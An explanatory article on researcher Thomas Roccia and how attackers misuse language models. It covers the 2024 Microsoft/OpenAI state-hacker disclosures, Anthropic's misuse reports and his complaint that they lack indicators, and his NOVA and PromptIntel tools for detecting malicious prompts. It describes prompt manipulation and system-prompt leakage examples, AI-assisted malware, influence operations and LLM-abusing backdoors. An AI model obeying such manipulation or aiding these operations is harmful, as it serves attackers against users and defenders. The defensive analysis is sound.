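# Thomas Roccia on how threat actors misuse large language models

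## Who is Thomas Roccia, and what did the 2024 reports on state hackers say?

Thomas Roccia is a security researcher who studies how attackers use large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He runs a company called SecurityBreak and previously worked at Microsoft and the antivirus company McAfee. Much of his writing on the subject responds to misuse reports, in which an AI or technology company describes how attackers used its models and what it did about it. Microsoft and OpenAI each published one on 14 February 2024, describing how five threat actors (people or groups that carry out hostile activity online) had used OpenAI's models while working for, or in line with, the governments of Russia, North Korea, Iran and China. Roccia used a list of attack methods taken from these reports as a starting point for his own work.

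### Career and affiliation

Roccia was a computer security practitioner before he worked on language models. In a 2025 interview for the CISO Tradecraft podcast episode *Unveiling AI and Crypto Threats*, he said that he started in IT support, took a master's degree in cybersecurity and then spent six years at McAfee. For the first three he did incident response, travelling to customers to help them deal with security emergencies. According to his old McAfee staff biography, *Thomas Roccia*, he also hunted for malware and ran penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a client's systems. He then moved to the Advanced Threat Research team, where he analysed malware, tracked criminal campaigns and worked with law enforcement. While at McAfee, he also led the Unprotect Project, an open database of the tricks malware uses to escape detection.

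In 2021 he moved from France to Australia to join Microsoft. He worked first on threat intelligence for Defender, the company's security software, and later in a team that researches security and AI. In the interview, he described building a small AI agent to go through a ransomware gang's leaked internal data, count the users and discussions, and pull out the addresses mentioned. The agent took about an hour and its report was "not perfect for sure", but he had spent a week writing code to deal with a similar leak three or four years earlier.

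He no longer seems to work at Microsoft, though his social media profile still listed him as a senior security researcher there in November 2025. The training organisation SANS now introduces him as the founder of SecurityBreak and describes his work at Microsoft and McAfee as past. The Australian Cyber Conference's speaker page, *Thomas Roccia*, gives SecurityBreak as his only affiliation and lists a session of his for 15 October 2026. Neither page gives a date for the change. He had long used the name SecurityBreak for his blog and personal projects before it became a company.

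He published SecurityBreak's *Why Prompts Are the New IOCs You Didn’t See Coming!* (2025), his main piece on misuse reports, on that blog. Near the top, he states that the post is his personal view and has no affiliation with his employer. In it he presents NOVA, a tool that checks the text people type into AI systems against written detection rules. He told CISO Tradecraft that he built it in his spare time. His opinions therefore can't be taken as Microsoft's position.

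Roccia was also not a complete outsider to the 2024 findings. His employer co-published them, and according to Black Hat's speaker page, *Thomas Roccia*, in August of that year he worked for Microsoft Threat Intelligence, the unit whose investigators had identified the groups' activity. He is therefore recommending his colleagues' work when he recommends the 2024 list, and the Anthropic report he criticizes came from a rival of OpenAI, which was then Microsoft's close partner. These ties don't make him wrong, but his endorsement of the list is weaker evidence of its worth than a stranger's would be. There is also no good reason to credit him with the Microsoft report itself, since none of these biographies mention it and he refers to it in his own post as something that "OpenAI and Microsoft released".

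### Traces, methods and the two catalogues

Suppose an attacker wants to read the email of a researcher at a think tank. The attacker registers a web domain that looks like a university's, emails the researcher under the name of a professor there, and attaches a document that installs malware when opened. The malware then connects to a server the attacker controls.

An investigator who examines the researcher's computer will find the false domain, the server's internet address, and the attachment's hash (a short string computed from a file and used to identify it). Security people call such traces indicators of compromise, or IOCs. They are useful because others can search for them. If the think tank shares the domain, a ministry can check whether anyone there received mail from it. Collecting and sharing such evidence is called threat intelligence. Roccia extracted internet addresses and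 cryptocurrency wallet addresses from the ransomware leak, and he counted both as indicators.

Indicators become outdated because an attacker can register a new domain in minutes. Habits are harder to change. This attacker's tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) are posing as an academic, sending a malicious attachment and controlling the malware from a remote server. These may well stay the same even when every address in the case has changed.

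Investigators need common names for TTPs so that they can compare them. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains two public catalogues for this purpose. ATT&CK covers attacks on computer systems in general, including the phishing email. ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems, and would apply if the attacker had hidden instructions in the email to trick the researcher's AI assistant into forwarding the inbox. MITRE (2023) worked with Microsoft to extend ATLAS to generative AI three months before the disclosures, and Microsoft was among the sixteen organisations that MITRE (2026) thanked for their part in the project that has developed ATLAS since.

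Now suppose the attacker asks a chatbot to write the professor's letter in better English. The phishing is still ordinary, and no AI system has been attacked, because the chatbot has done what it does for everyone. The chatbot's help may still be worth recording, but it does not fit neatly into a catalogue of attacks on computers or one of attacks on AI. Microsoft's list of methods dealt with cases like this.

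### What the five groups did

When the investigation began, Microsoft was already tracking more than 300 threat actors, including 160 state groups, through the online identities and servers they used. Microsoft collected activity from infrastructure it had tied to known groups and passed it to OpenAI, which could then look for abuse on its own platform. The two companies named five groups and shut down their accounts.

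Forest Blizzard, which other researchers call APT28 or Fancy Bear, belongs to Russian military intelligence. It asked the models about satellite communication protocols and radar imaging, which Microsoft thought might be relevant to the war in Ukraine. It also asked for help writing basic scripts for tasks such as handling files and selecting data. Microsoft interpreted these requests as the group trying out a new technology.

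The North Korean group Emerald Sleet came closest to the phishing example above. In 2023 it posed as universities and charities to get experts on North Korea to share their views. It used the models to identify those experts and the think tanks that employed them, and to draft text, probably for its emails. It also asked the models about publicly known software flaws, including one from 2022 in a Microsoft support tool, and for help with simple scripts and web technologies.

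Microsoft linked Crimson Sandstorm to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The group had the models write phishing emails, including one posing as an international development agency and another meant to lure prominent feminists to a website it had built. It asked for code, including code for collecting data from websites and emailing information from a computer. It also sought help avoiding detection on a machine it had broken into, including how to turn off antivirus software.

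Two of the groups were Chinese. Charcoal Typhoon's targets included institutions in Taiwan, Mongolia and France, as well as critics of China's policies abroad. It used the models to research companies and security tools, write and correct scripts, translate text, and draft messages that could win a target's trust. It also asked about the kind of commands an intruder needs after breaking in. Salmon Typhoon, which had previously targeted American defence contractors, used the models much like a search engine, looking up intelligence agencies, notable people and other hacking groups. It also used them to translate technical papers and, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), to research common ways to hide a running program on a computer. When it asked for code that looked malicious, the model refused.

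Most of these requests would have seemed innocent from anybody else. Students ask how to select data from a file, and engineers ask about radar. Microsoft could call the requests reconnaissance or attack preparation because it knew, or believed it knew, who was asking. It inferred their purposes from each group's past behaviour, so its wording often includes "likely" and "suggest".

### The list of methods

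Microsoft named the methods in an appendix and proposed the names as a common vocabulary to be mapped to ATT&CK or ATLAS. The right-hand column below lists these names alongside the profiles of the five groups.

| Method | What the attacker uses the model for | Groups given this label |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-informed reconnaissance | Gathering information on technologies and possible weaknesses | Forest Blizzard, Emerald Sleet, Charcoal Typhoon, Salmon Typhoon |
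| LLM-enhanced scripting techniques | Writing or improving scripts | All five |
| LLM-aided development | Building tools and programs, including malware | None |
| LLM-supported social engineering | Translation and messages to win over or manipulate targets | Emerald Sleet, Crimson Sandstorm, Charcoal Typhoon |
| LLM-assisted vulnerability research | Understanding and finding flaws in software | Emerald Sleet |
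| LLM-optimized payload crafting | Creating and refining the code that an attack delivers | None |
| LLM-enhanced anomaly detection evasion | Making hostile activity blend in with normal activity | Crimson Sandstorm |
| LLM-directed security feature bypass | Finding ways round protections such as two-factor authentication | None |
| LLM-advised resource development | Making or changing tools, and planning operations | None |

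The list in the disclosure's appendix has nine entries, though some summaries give eight. Campus Technology's *Microsoft, OpenAI Shut Down State-Sponsored Hackers Using OpenAI LLMs* (2024), a trade press report published the day after the disclosure, also gives nine.

The nine labels in the appendix leave out two that Microsoft used in the profiles, "LLM-refined operational command techniques" for both Chinese groups and "LLM-aided technical translation and explanation" for Salmon Typhoon. Microsoft assigned four of the appendix's entries to none of the five groups. It explained that the list also drew on "other potential misuse of AI" beyond the cases it had just described, so part of the list is anticipated misuse. Microsoft also applied the labels loosely. It wrote that Charcoal Typhoon used the models to support the development of tools, but did not give it the label for development.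 The list works as a first draft of a vocabulary, but not as a count of what state hackers were doing with language models in 2023, and it is a misreading to cite all nine methods as observed behaviour of the five groups.

### How much the models helped, as of early 2024

Microsoft wrote that neither it nor OpenAI had yet seen "particularly novel or unique" attack techniques result from the groups' use of AI, and that their research had identified no significant attacks using the models they monitored closely. It described AI as another productivity tool for attackers and said it was publishing to expose "early-stage, incremental moves". OpenAI judged that GPT-4, its leading model at the time, offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious tasks beyond what attackers could already do with public non-AI tools.

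OpenAI based its statement on earlier red-team tests, in which it and outside security experts had assessed what the model could do for an attacker. It added only that the five groups' behaviour was consistent with the results. Microsoft's statement was about observed use, but Microsoft could detect only groups whose infrastructure it already knew, on models whose operator was cooperating. It would have missed an unknown group, or a known one running a freely downloadable model on its own hardware. Both companies also had a commercial interest in a reassuring answer, although the details they published do support it, since regular expressions, translations and a two-year-old software flaw do not amount to a new kind of attack.

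The finding reflects the evidence available in 2024. Microsoft has since added a note at the top of the page pointing readers to newer research from March 2026, and investigators now have richer material. For example, in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, Biasini (2026) analysed prompt logs for the security firm Cisco Talos. The logs came from attackers' own machines, some of which were running AI coding agents.

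### What Roccia took from the disclosures

Roccia wrote briefly about the two reports in 2025, more than a year after they came out. In the SecurityBreak post, he introduced ATLAS to readers who did not know it, then described the Microsoft and OpenAI list as a proposal to complement ATLAS by mapping the use of language models to attackers' TTPs. He had made an infographic of the list for analysts to keep as a reference. He did not mention the five groups in the post, or the companies' view that the models had added little.

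The choice makes sense for someone with his background. An analyst can apply a set of names for the methods to later reports from any company, whereas knowing which group asked which question in 2023 is of little use two years later because the accounts are gone. Later in the same post, Roccia looked for such methods in four cases that Anthropic had described.

He called them "LLM TTPs" and said he had coined the term, but that he was not sure whether an official one existed. Microsoft had already used a similar term, "LLM-themed TTPs", in 2024. Roccia's term is broader than Microsoft's nine methods, which all concern what attackers get out of a model. It also covers what they do to a model, such as getting round its safeguards. In October 2025, Roccia (2025) pointed out to his followers that OpenAI's latest misuse report contained three new LLM TTPs.

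## What does he find missing from AI companies' misuse reports?

In a SecurityBreak post, Roccia explained his criticism of misuse reports by examining one, *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), which describes four cases of misuse of Anthropic's Claude models. The report's title is dated March 2025, but Anthropic published it on 23 April. Roccia called the report "super interesting" and praised the team's work, but objected that it described what the attackers did without giving analysts the details they would need to act on it.

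### The four cases

The case Anthropic considered most novel was a commercial service that ran more than 100 fake accounts on Twitter/X and Facebook for clients in several countries. The operator gave each account a persona with its own political leanings. Claude wrote replies in the right language and, more unusually, decided whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore a real user's post. The fake accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones. None of their content went viral, but Anthropic thought the operator wanted steady engagement with moderate political messages instead. Anthropic offered no evidence that the operation changed anyone's views. The messages resembled those of state-backed campaigns, but Anthropic could not confirm a link to any government.

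Another operator wanted to break into internet-connected security cameras using leaked usernames and passwords. The operator was already a capable developer and had access to commercial databases of breached data and to private communities that trade stealer logs (collections of passwords that malware has copied from infected computers). Claude rewrote the operator's tools for collecting data from websites, wrote scripts to gather target addresses, and helped build a system for processing stealer logs posted on Telegram. Anthropic did not know whether the operator got into any cameras.

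The recruitment fraud was simpler. The scammers posed as hiring managers at real companies to get personal information from job seekers, mainly in Eastern Europe. They asked Claude to make their clumsy English read like a native speaker's and to prepare interview questions. Anthropic did not confirm any successful scams.

Claude helped the novice malware writer, who had little coding skill, turn a simple script generator into a program with a graphical interface for producing malicious files that security software would miss. A separate toolkit gained facial recognition and dark-web scanning. Anthropic had not confirmed that anyone used the malware in a real attack.

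In three of the four cases, Anthropic could see an attacker preparing but not what happened next. This matters for Roccia's complaint because people outside the company might have been able to find out.

### What a defender could do with the missing details

Roccia listed six omissions and said there were others. The first was indicators of compromise; he found none "of any sort". If Anthropic had published a hash of the novice's malware, an antivirus company could have checked whether the file had turned up on any customer's computer. But Anthropic may not have had a hash to publish, because a person who builds a program with a chatbot's help usually produces the finished file on their own machine, where the chatbot's maker never sees it.

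He also wanted internet addresses, account details and API keys (the codes programs use to identify themselves to online services). A banned attacker may move to a different chatbot, and another AI company could check for this using an email or internet address. An API key is mainly useful to the service that issued it, which can look up how it has been used and then cancel it.

Anthropic wrote little about the victims. Roccia wanted to know more about the credentials the attackers had accessed and which industries the recruitment scammers had targeted. With this information, the maker of an affected camera could tell owners to change their passwords, and employers in a targeted industry could warn applicants about false recruiters.

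He wanted the names of the fake accounts in the influence operation, though he acknowledged that Anthropic had shown screenshots and some of the content. With the names, X and Facebook could remove any accounts still active, and outside researchers could check how many real people the accounts had reached and look for others that behaved similarly. This is probably the strongest item on his list, because it concerns the only operation known to have reached the public and Anthropic must have had some record of the accounts to count them.

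For the malware, he wanted code samples, technical details and the command-and-control infrastructure, the servers an attacker uses to control infected machines. Defenders can block connections to those servers and write detection rules from the code. They could also have judged for themselves whether the novice's program was as sophisticated as Anthropic believed.

The last missing item was the attackers' prompts, which Roccia considered "very important". A company that runs its own AI assistant could use them to search its logs for similar requests. They would also help readers judge how much the model contributed, since an attacker who asks for a finished program needs more help than one who asks for a correction to a nearly complete one. Anthropic published none, so Roccia made up likely ones from the case descriptions.

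### How later reports compare

Three later reports show whether these omissions were limited to one document. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published on 5 November 2025, covered attackers' use of Google's Gemini models and malware that queries a language model while running. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published later that month, described a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) followed on 10 September 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* called this last report the company's most detailed account of Claude misuse. An Associated Press story, which WDBO ran as *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, noted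 that the report included snippets of malicious code and prompts.

| What Roccia wanted | Anthropic, March 2025 | Google Threat Intelligence Group, November 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators of compromise | None | File names and folder paths, but no hashes or internet addresses in the web version | None | Domains, internet addresses and Telegram IDs in some cases |
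| Attackers' account details | None | Names of hacking groups only | A code name for the group | Some aliases and handles |
| Victims' industries | None | Some | Technology, finance, chemicals, government | Named in many cases |
| Influence accounts | Screenshots, no names | None | Does not apply | Fake news sites and social media accounts |
| Code samples | None | A screenshot | None | Snippets |
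| Prompts | None | Two at length, others in fragments | None | Snippets |

On the day Google's report appeared, Roccia (2025) told his followers that it had a lot of actionable information and called it "Great work", even though he worked for Microsoft, a competitor, at the time. The report doesn't meet all his demands, because the web version has no list of addresses or disabled accounts, but it names several families of malware, explains how each one uses a language model and quotes some of the prompts. He didn't say what impressed him, but his earlier list suggests that the technical detail and the prompts mattered a lot.

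Google could also publish its longest quotations more easily because they came from malware and didn't reveal anyone's conversation with Gemini. APT28, the Russian group Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard, used this malware, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. The quoted text was the instructions that the program contained and sent to a model called Qwen through the hosting platform Hugging Face. Google quoted only short phrases from Gemini conversations, such as an attacker's claim to be taking part in a hacking competition.

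Other researchers made the same complaint about Anthropic's November report. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that without indicators, organisations could not tell whether the same campaign had hit them too. He contrasted the report with a recent publication on Chinese espionage by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners, which included detailed indicators. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, a security consultant complained that defenders had not received a single indicator. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, came closest to Roccia's list. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks, but wrote that defenders would find it harder to learn from them without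 specifics such as prompts, code samples and failures.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, also objected to the lack of indicators, but he told his LinkedIn followers that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Anthropic wrote that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools for testing security. A hash of one of those tools would have been a poor indicator because it would also match many legitimate testers. The addresses of the group's own servers would have been more useful.

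The September 2026 report comes much closer to what Roccia had asked for. It covers a network of about 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency, a business similar to the influence service of 2025. This time Anthropic printed a sample of the sites with their matching X accounts and offered the full list separately. The indicators are less useful in some other cases. For a Chinese operation that compiled files on religious leaders, they included report templates and official vocabulary. A firewall can't block those, though another AI company could search its users' prompts for them. There is no sign that Roccia's post prompted the change.

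### Why companies hold details back

Anthropic told its critics in 2025 that it did share indicators, but privately. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that it had passed indicators from the espionage case to technology firms, research labs and other organisations it had information-sharing agreements with. He said this was "not something that we wanted to share with the general public". He also said he could not reveal all the evidence that pointed to China. The article does not report his reasons for either decision. Anthropic (2025) had already said in August that it had shared indicators of misuse with outside safety teams.

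Anthropic did explain some of its omissions in 2026. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries involved in five cases about biological research, saying that the people were working scientists, that it did not claim they meant any harm, and that identifying them or their laboratories could expose them to harm.

Similar risks apply to parts of Roccia's list, although this is an inference and not a reason the companies gave. A scammer's conversation with a chatbot may contain a victim's name and messages, which the company would have to remove before publishing the prompts. Publishing API keys would be riskier. One hacktivist in the 2026 report ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, and any reader could misuse a working key printed in a report the same way. A company could safely report the key to its owner or the service that issued it, but shouldn't publish it while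 it still works.

Attackers can also learn from what companies publish. When a Chinese company built a network of deceptive dating apps, Anthropic published domains and other technical traces but sent some details of how the apps evaded app store review directly to Apple and Google, probably because other fraudsters could have copied the method. The same concern would apply to a prompt that got Claude past a refusal. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the recruitment scammers' prompts, because people don't need an example to ask for better English.

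None of the companies said that publication would have spoiled an investigation, but it could. An attacker who finds a server's address in a report knows to abandon the server, and investigators can then no longer watch who connects to it. AI companies sometimes hold such evidence. An Iranian group gave Gemini a script that contained the domain of its control server and an encryption key, and Google Threat Intelligence Group used the information to disrupt the group's campaign. The web version of Google's report doesn't include the domain or the key.

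Once an attacker has moved on, there is less reason for secrecy, but the old indicators are also less useful. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. A hash of one version might soon be out of date, whereas Anthropic could publish the group's methods without naming a victim or revealing a key.

Private sharing avoids many of these risks, but it leaves out any organisation that has no agreement with the company. A small think tank targeted by state hackers may never receive the indicators. Outside researchers also cannot check the company's account. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) includes a post in which Beaumont suggested that Anthropic had left out indicators to avoid criticism that the attack should matter little to defenders.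 The outlet had asked Anthropic for technical information and received no answer. Klein's account of private sharing is a more ordinary explanation, but readers without access to the indicators could not verify it.

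## Can attackers' prompts serve as evidence of misuse?

Roccia singled out the attackers' prompts as very important among the details missing from Anthropic's report. He has built a vocabulary, a detection tool and a public database on the idea that defenders can collect, share and search for prompts much as they do malicious domains and file hashes. The idea works best for prompts that only an attacker would send, such as instructions built into malware. It works much less well for the requests that most misuse reports describe, because honest people make them too.

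### LLM TTPs and indicators of prompt compromise

Roccia's SecurityBreak post describes LLM TTPs as the methods attackers use to "abuse, misuse, or exploit" large language models. OpenAI has kept using Microsoft's 2024 list of such methods under the name "LLM ATT&CK Framework". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) sorts attackers' requests under six of the framework's labels. Roccia counted three additions to the list, and two of the six labels have no counterpart in Microsoft's appendix. "LLM-Assisted Post-Compromise Activity" covers help with what an intruder does after breaking in, such as collecting saved passwords from a browser. OpenAI applied "LLM Guided Infrastructure Profiling" to building the servers and connections an attacker uses to control infected machines, though the name suggests a kind of research. The other four labels repeat or reword older names.

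For a 2026 study of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic summarised each account's activity, extracted the methods and mapped them to the ordinary ATT&CK catalogue rather than Microsoft's list. The two companies therefore describe similar behaviour in different terms, a problem Microsoft's list was meant to solve.

Roccia's other term, indicator of prompt compromise (IoPC), refers to the trace a method leaves. *When Chat Becomes Compromise* (2025), a summary by the security company Anvilogic of the post in which he set out the idea, quotes him defining IoPCs as "patterns or artifacts within prompts" that point to possible exploitation, abuse or misuse of a model. If a gang's method is to have a chatbot polish its scam messages, the IoPC is the recognisable wording of its requests. Roccia sorts IoPCs into four categories, illustrated below with invented, harmless examples.

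| Category | What it covers | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt manipulation | Attempts to make a model drop or change its instructions | A customer tells a shop's chatbot to forget its rules and talk like a pirate |
| Abuse of legitimate functions | Ordinary requests made for a bad purpose | An employee asks for a polite email about a dentist's appointment that doesn't exist |
| Suspicious patterns | Reused templates, disguised characters, chained instructions | Forty accounts ask for the same birthday poem and change only the name |
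| Abnormal outputs | Answers that suggest something has gone wrong | A recipe assistant answers a question about soup by printing its own hidden instructions |

The categories overlap, since a reused template may also be an attempt at manipulation. Abnormal outputs don't fit Roccia's definition well, because they appear in the model's answer, not the prompt. They are still worth watching for, because an answer that contains a password is better evidence of a successful attack than a prompt that asks for one.

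Most of the activity described in the misuse reports is abuse of legitimate functions. This category is also the hardest to detect from text alone, because the employee who invented a dentist would type the same thing as an employee who had a real one.

### How NOVA and PromptIntel work

Roccia's open-source tool NOVA checks prompts against rules that he modelled on YARA, a language malware analysts use to describe suspicious files. A NOVA rule can look for keywords, either as exact text or as a regular expression, which is a pattern that matches a family of similar strings. NOVA can also score how close the prompt is in meaning to a phrase the analyst has written, and the rule sets the minimum score for a match. The analyst can also write a question about the prompt for a language model to answer, such as whether it is an attempt to get round a safety rule. A condition at the end of the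 rule joins these tests with "and" or "or".

Keyword matching is predictable but easy to evade. David Greenwood of dogesec, which makes threat intelligence software, pointed out that an attacker can defeat an exact match by rephrasing the request or changing its tone. Comparing meanings catches some of these changes. A language model can consider more of the request, but Roccia told CISO Tradecraft that these models give a different output each time. A rule that depends on one might therefore flag a prompt today and pass it tomorrow. The analyst also has to choose how to combine the tests. Joining them with "or" catches more attackers but also flags more innocent people, while "and" reduces both.

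On 12 October 2025, Roccia announced PromptIntel, a community database of adversarial prompts, his term for any prompt with a harmful purpose. One record that dogesec reproduced contains a request for code that receives commands over a network and runs them. It also lists a NOVA rule, a severity rating, the category ("abuse"), the type of threat, the model involved and the hashes of six malware files. The hashes are particularly useful because the request alone could have come from a student on a networking course.

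The same record shows why a security team should be careful about importing the data automatically. The threat actor field contains "anonymous researcher". The severity is medium in the record but high in the rule it contains, and no other user had rated the entry. These problems are ordinary for a volunteer project, but a team that received an alert from this rule might overestimate how much anyone had confirmed.

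### The recruitment fraud prompts

Anthropic described a recruitment fraud case in which scammers posing as hiring managers used Claude to improve their English. Roccia wrote five prompts that the scammers might have used. The first was "Rewrite this job posting to appear professional and native English."

Roccia wrote in the SecurityBreak post that he had created these prompts from the report "with help of AI models" and that they were "mainly based on assumptions", so they are not evidence of what the scammers typed. He published NOVA rules with his reconstructions of the four Anthropic cases, and wrote that the rules should detect prompts similar to those the report described.

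Some of the guesses are less believable than others. One asks the model to improve "this scam email" and another wants interview questions for a "fake" job. A scammer doesn't need either word and has good reason to avoid both, since the model might refuse. OpenAI found in October 2025 that its models consistently refused openly malicious requests, and that the attackers generally made innocent-looking ones and probably misused the results elsewhere. A rule that relied on the words "scam" and "fake" would do well on Roccia's examples but could miss real attackers.

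The job posting prompt is more realistic because nothing in it is suspicious. A hypothetical rule, not taken from Roccia, might look for "job posting" and "native English", compare the prompt's meaning with the phrase "make a recruitment message sound credible", and use a model to judge whether the user wants help posing as a recruiter. If a small Romanian engineering firm that wanted to hire in English typed exactly what the scammer typed, both the keywords and the meaning would match. The model would have only that same text to judge, so the rule would flag both users or neither, however its thresholds were set.

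The problem also affects rules named after particular attackers. Nova Hunting's public *Nova Rules Collection* has rules for three of the five groups in the 2024 reports, though none named for recruitment fraud. One is for Forest Blizzard, the Russian group that asked about satellites and radar. A match with that rule might justify a closer look at an account, but it would not show that Russian military intelligence was using the account.

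### False alarms

A rule that separates most malicious prompts from most honest ones will still produce mainly false alarms if malicious prompts are rare. Suppose a company's assistant receives a million prompts, of which 100 are malicious, and a rule catches 95% of the malicious prompts but wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. The rule produces 95 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. For half of the alerts to be real, it could wrongly flag only about one honest prompt in 10,500.

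The same rule would be much more useful on accounts already under suspicion. If one in ten of their prompts were malicious, a thousand prompts would produce 95 true alerts and only nine false ones. In both examples, an alert multiplies the odds that a prompt is malicious by 95, which is the 95% detection rate divided by the 1% false-alarm rate. That raises starting odds of 1 to 9,999 to about 1 to 105, and starting odds of 1 to 9 to better than 10 to 1.

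A multiplier of 95 is far too high for the job posting prompt. The rule would flag honest employers who made that request about as often as scammers who did, so an alert would barely change the odds that the user is a scammer.

OpenAI says that a "meaningful share" of the threat activity it sees falls into this grey zone, including requests to translate text, modify code or build a website. It therefore looks for patterns in a threat actor's behaviour rather than judging single exchanges. In its October 2025 report, it tied a group of accounts to Russian-speaking criminals partly because the users posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for such groups. The report also describes a set of Chinese-language accounts, at least one of which was registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. In both cases the prompts showed what the attackers wanted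 from the model, but evidence from outside the conversations helped to identify them.

Scammers' words also appear in prompts from their targets, who often paste a suspicious message into ChatGPT and ask whether it is a scam. OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them. A rule that searched for the language of investment fraud would therefore flag many people who were checking a suspicious message.

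Attackers could also read the rules and adapt, since NOVA's collection and PromptIntel are both public. At least one scam network has responded to a much vaguer warning. After months of online discussion about long dashes as a sign of AI writing, scammers probably based in Cambodia told ChatGPT to leave them out. That instruction is a poor indicator of misuse because many honest writers give it too.

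Roccia's comparison between prompts and traditional indicators is strongest for prompts inside malware, which avoid most of these difficulties. PROMPTSTEAL, the Russian malware in Google's November 2025 report, carried its own instructions for a language model. A program like that can send the same text from every infected computer, and an honest user is unlikely to send it by chance. The company hosting the model could search its records for the exact words, much as an antivirus company searches for a hash. Anvilogic reports that Roccia has also pointed to malicious software packages with built-in prompts for finding passwords and other secrets.

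### Who can see the prompts

Defenders can search only the prompts that pass through systems they control. Roccia described NOVA to CISO Tradecraft as a kind of "AI firewall" that scans a prompt before it reaches the model. A bank could use it to protect its customer service chatbot from someone trying to extract account details. But the recruitment scammers were using Claude, so the bank would never have received their prompts, even if they were impersonating its own recruiters. Anthropic, or any other company whose assistant they tried, could have run a NOVA rule on their conversations.

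G Mark Hardy, who hosts the podcast, pointed out that a malicious user would first try to get round the filter and reach the model directly. NOVA therefore helps only if the company has closed the other routes to the model. The company also has to keep the prompts if it wants to search them later. According to dogesec, organisations rarely record prompts in as much detail as other security data.

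AI companies see much more, but each sees only the activity on its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation. OpenAI's report from the previous October describes a Russian influence operation called Stop News, which used ChatGPT to write prompts for its videos and apparently took them to another company's model. OpenAI could read the prompts but could not confirm which service had made the videos.

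Companies can sometimes combine what each has seen of an operation. OpenAI linked the influence operation in Anthropic's March 2025 report to one it had disrupted the year before, under the name A2Z, and credited Anthropic's "timely and detailed reporting" for the connection. This somewhat weakens Roccia's criticism of that report, because OpenAI recognised the operation even though Anthropic had published no prompts or account names. But it supports his broader case for sharing, since neither company could have seen the whole operation alone.

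If attackers download a model and run it on their own computers, the prompts may be visible to no one else. Investigators would then have to recover the records from those computers, as Cisco Talos did with the logs it analysed in 2026. Such records can show what an attacker did, but usually too late to stop it.

In one case, attackers used an AI company's service without prompting a model, so there were no prompts to find. Microsoft's *SesameOp novel backdoor uses OpenAI Assistants API for command and control* (2025) describes malware that its incident response team discovered in July 2025, in a network where the intruders had been present for months. The attackers left encrypted commands in an OpenAI account. The malware collected the commands, decrypted them, ran them on the infected computer and sent encrypted results back through the same account. Roccia pointed out to his followers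 that this happened "without any model inference", meaning that no language model processed the messages.

A NOVA rule would have had no meaningful text to match. The useful evidence was of an older kind. Microsoft shared its findings with OpenAI, which identified and disabled an API key and the account behind it. Microsoft also published a search that shows defenders which programs on their computers connect to OpenAI. An unfamiliar program is worth investigating, whatever it is sending. SesameOp shows that an attack can abuse an AI service without leaving an IoPC. This does not refute Roccia, who never proposed that prompts should replace other indicators.

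### Roccia's case for local rules and monitoring

Roccia answers some of these problems. He told CISO Tradecraft that the usual safeguards are models trained to recognise particular attacks, such as prompt injection, in which hidden or hostile instructions take over an AI system. An organisation can't add other concerns to those models, but with NOVA its analysts can write rules for them.

This is a good argument, and it also helps with false alarms. Greenwood points out that the same prompt can be harmless in one system and dangerous in another. A request to polish a job posting is ordinary on a general chatbot but would be odd on a hospital's appointment assistant. A request for every customer's records might be routine for an auditor's tool and alarming on a public website. An analyst who knows what a system is for can write rules that flag requests its honest users have little reason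 to make. That knowledge would not have helped Anthropic much with the recruitment scammers, because Claude is meant to be used for almost everything.

Roccia also doesn't insist on blocking every match. Anvilogic quotes him describing an IoPC as something to "detect, block, or at the very least monitor". With monitoring, the Romanian firm wouldn't be refused, and an analyst could wait to see whether the same account later asks for messages to candidates in the name of a company it doesn't belong to. But someone still has to review the alerts. In the invented example above, an analyst who spent one minute on each of the 10,094 alerts would need about 168 hours to find the 95 real ones. Monitoring is more practical when a match adds to other evidence about an account than when it triggers an investigation by itself.

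Others have begun to build on Roccia's work. dogesec proposed a way to describe prompts in STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat intelligence. STIX has no object for prompts, so Greenwood created one. His first version matched a prompt's exact text, which a small change of wording would have defeated, so in a follow-up he used the NOVA rule itself instead. Filigran, the company behind the threat intelligence platform OpenCTI, lists a connector that imports PromptIntel records. It creates an exact-match indicator for every prompt and adds a NOVA indicator if the record contains a rule. For prompts without a rule, users get only the fragile exact-match indicator.

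These projects show that prompts can pass through the systems analysts already use, but not how many organisations use the projects or whether anyone has caught an attacker as a result. On GitHub, where developers can star projects that interest them, Nova Hunting had 88 stars for the NOVA framework in February 2026 and 274 for a related scanner that checks the tools and skills people add to AI agents. In May 2026, the newest packaged release of NOVA listed on PyPI (2025) was more than a year old. Roccia, writing as fr0gger, warned in *NOVA*, the page that accompanies that release, that the tool was still in beta and might have bugs. That page, the public rules collection and his SecurityBreak post give no measured detection or false-alarm rates.

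## How far does he think language models change what attackers can do?

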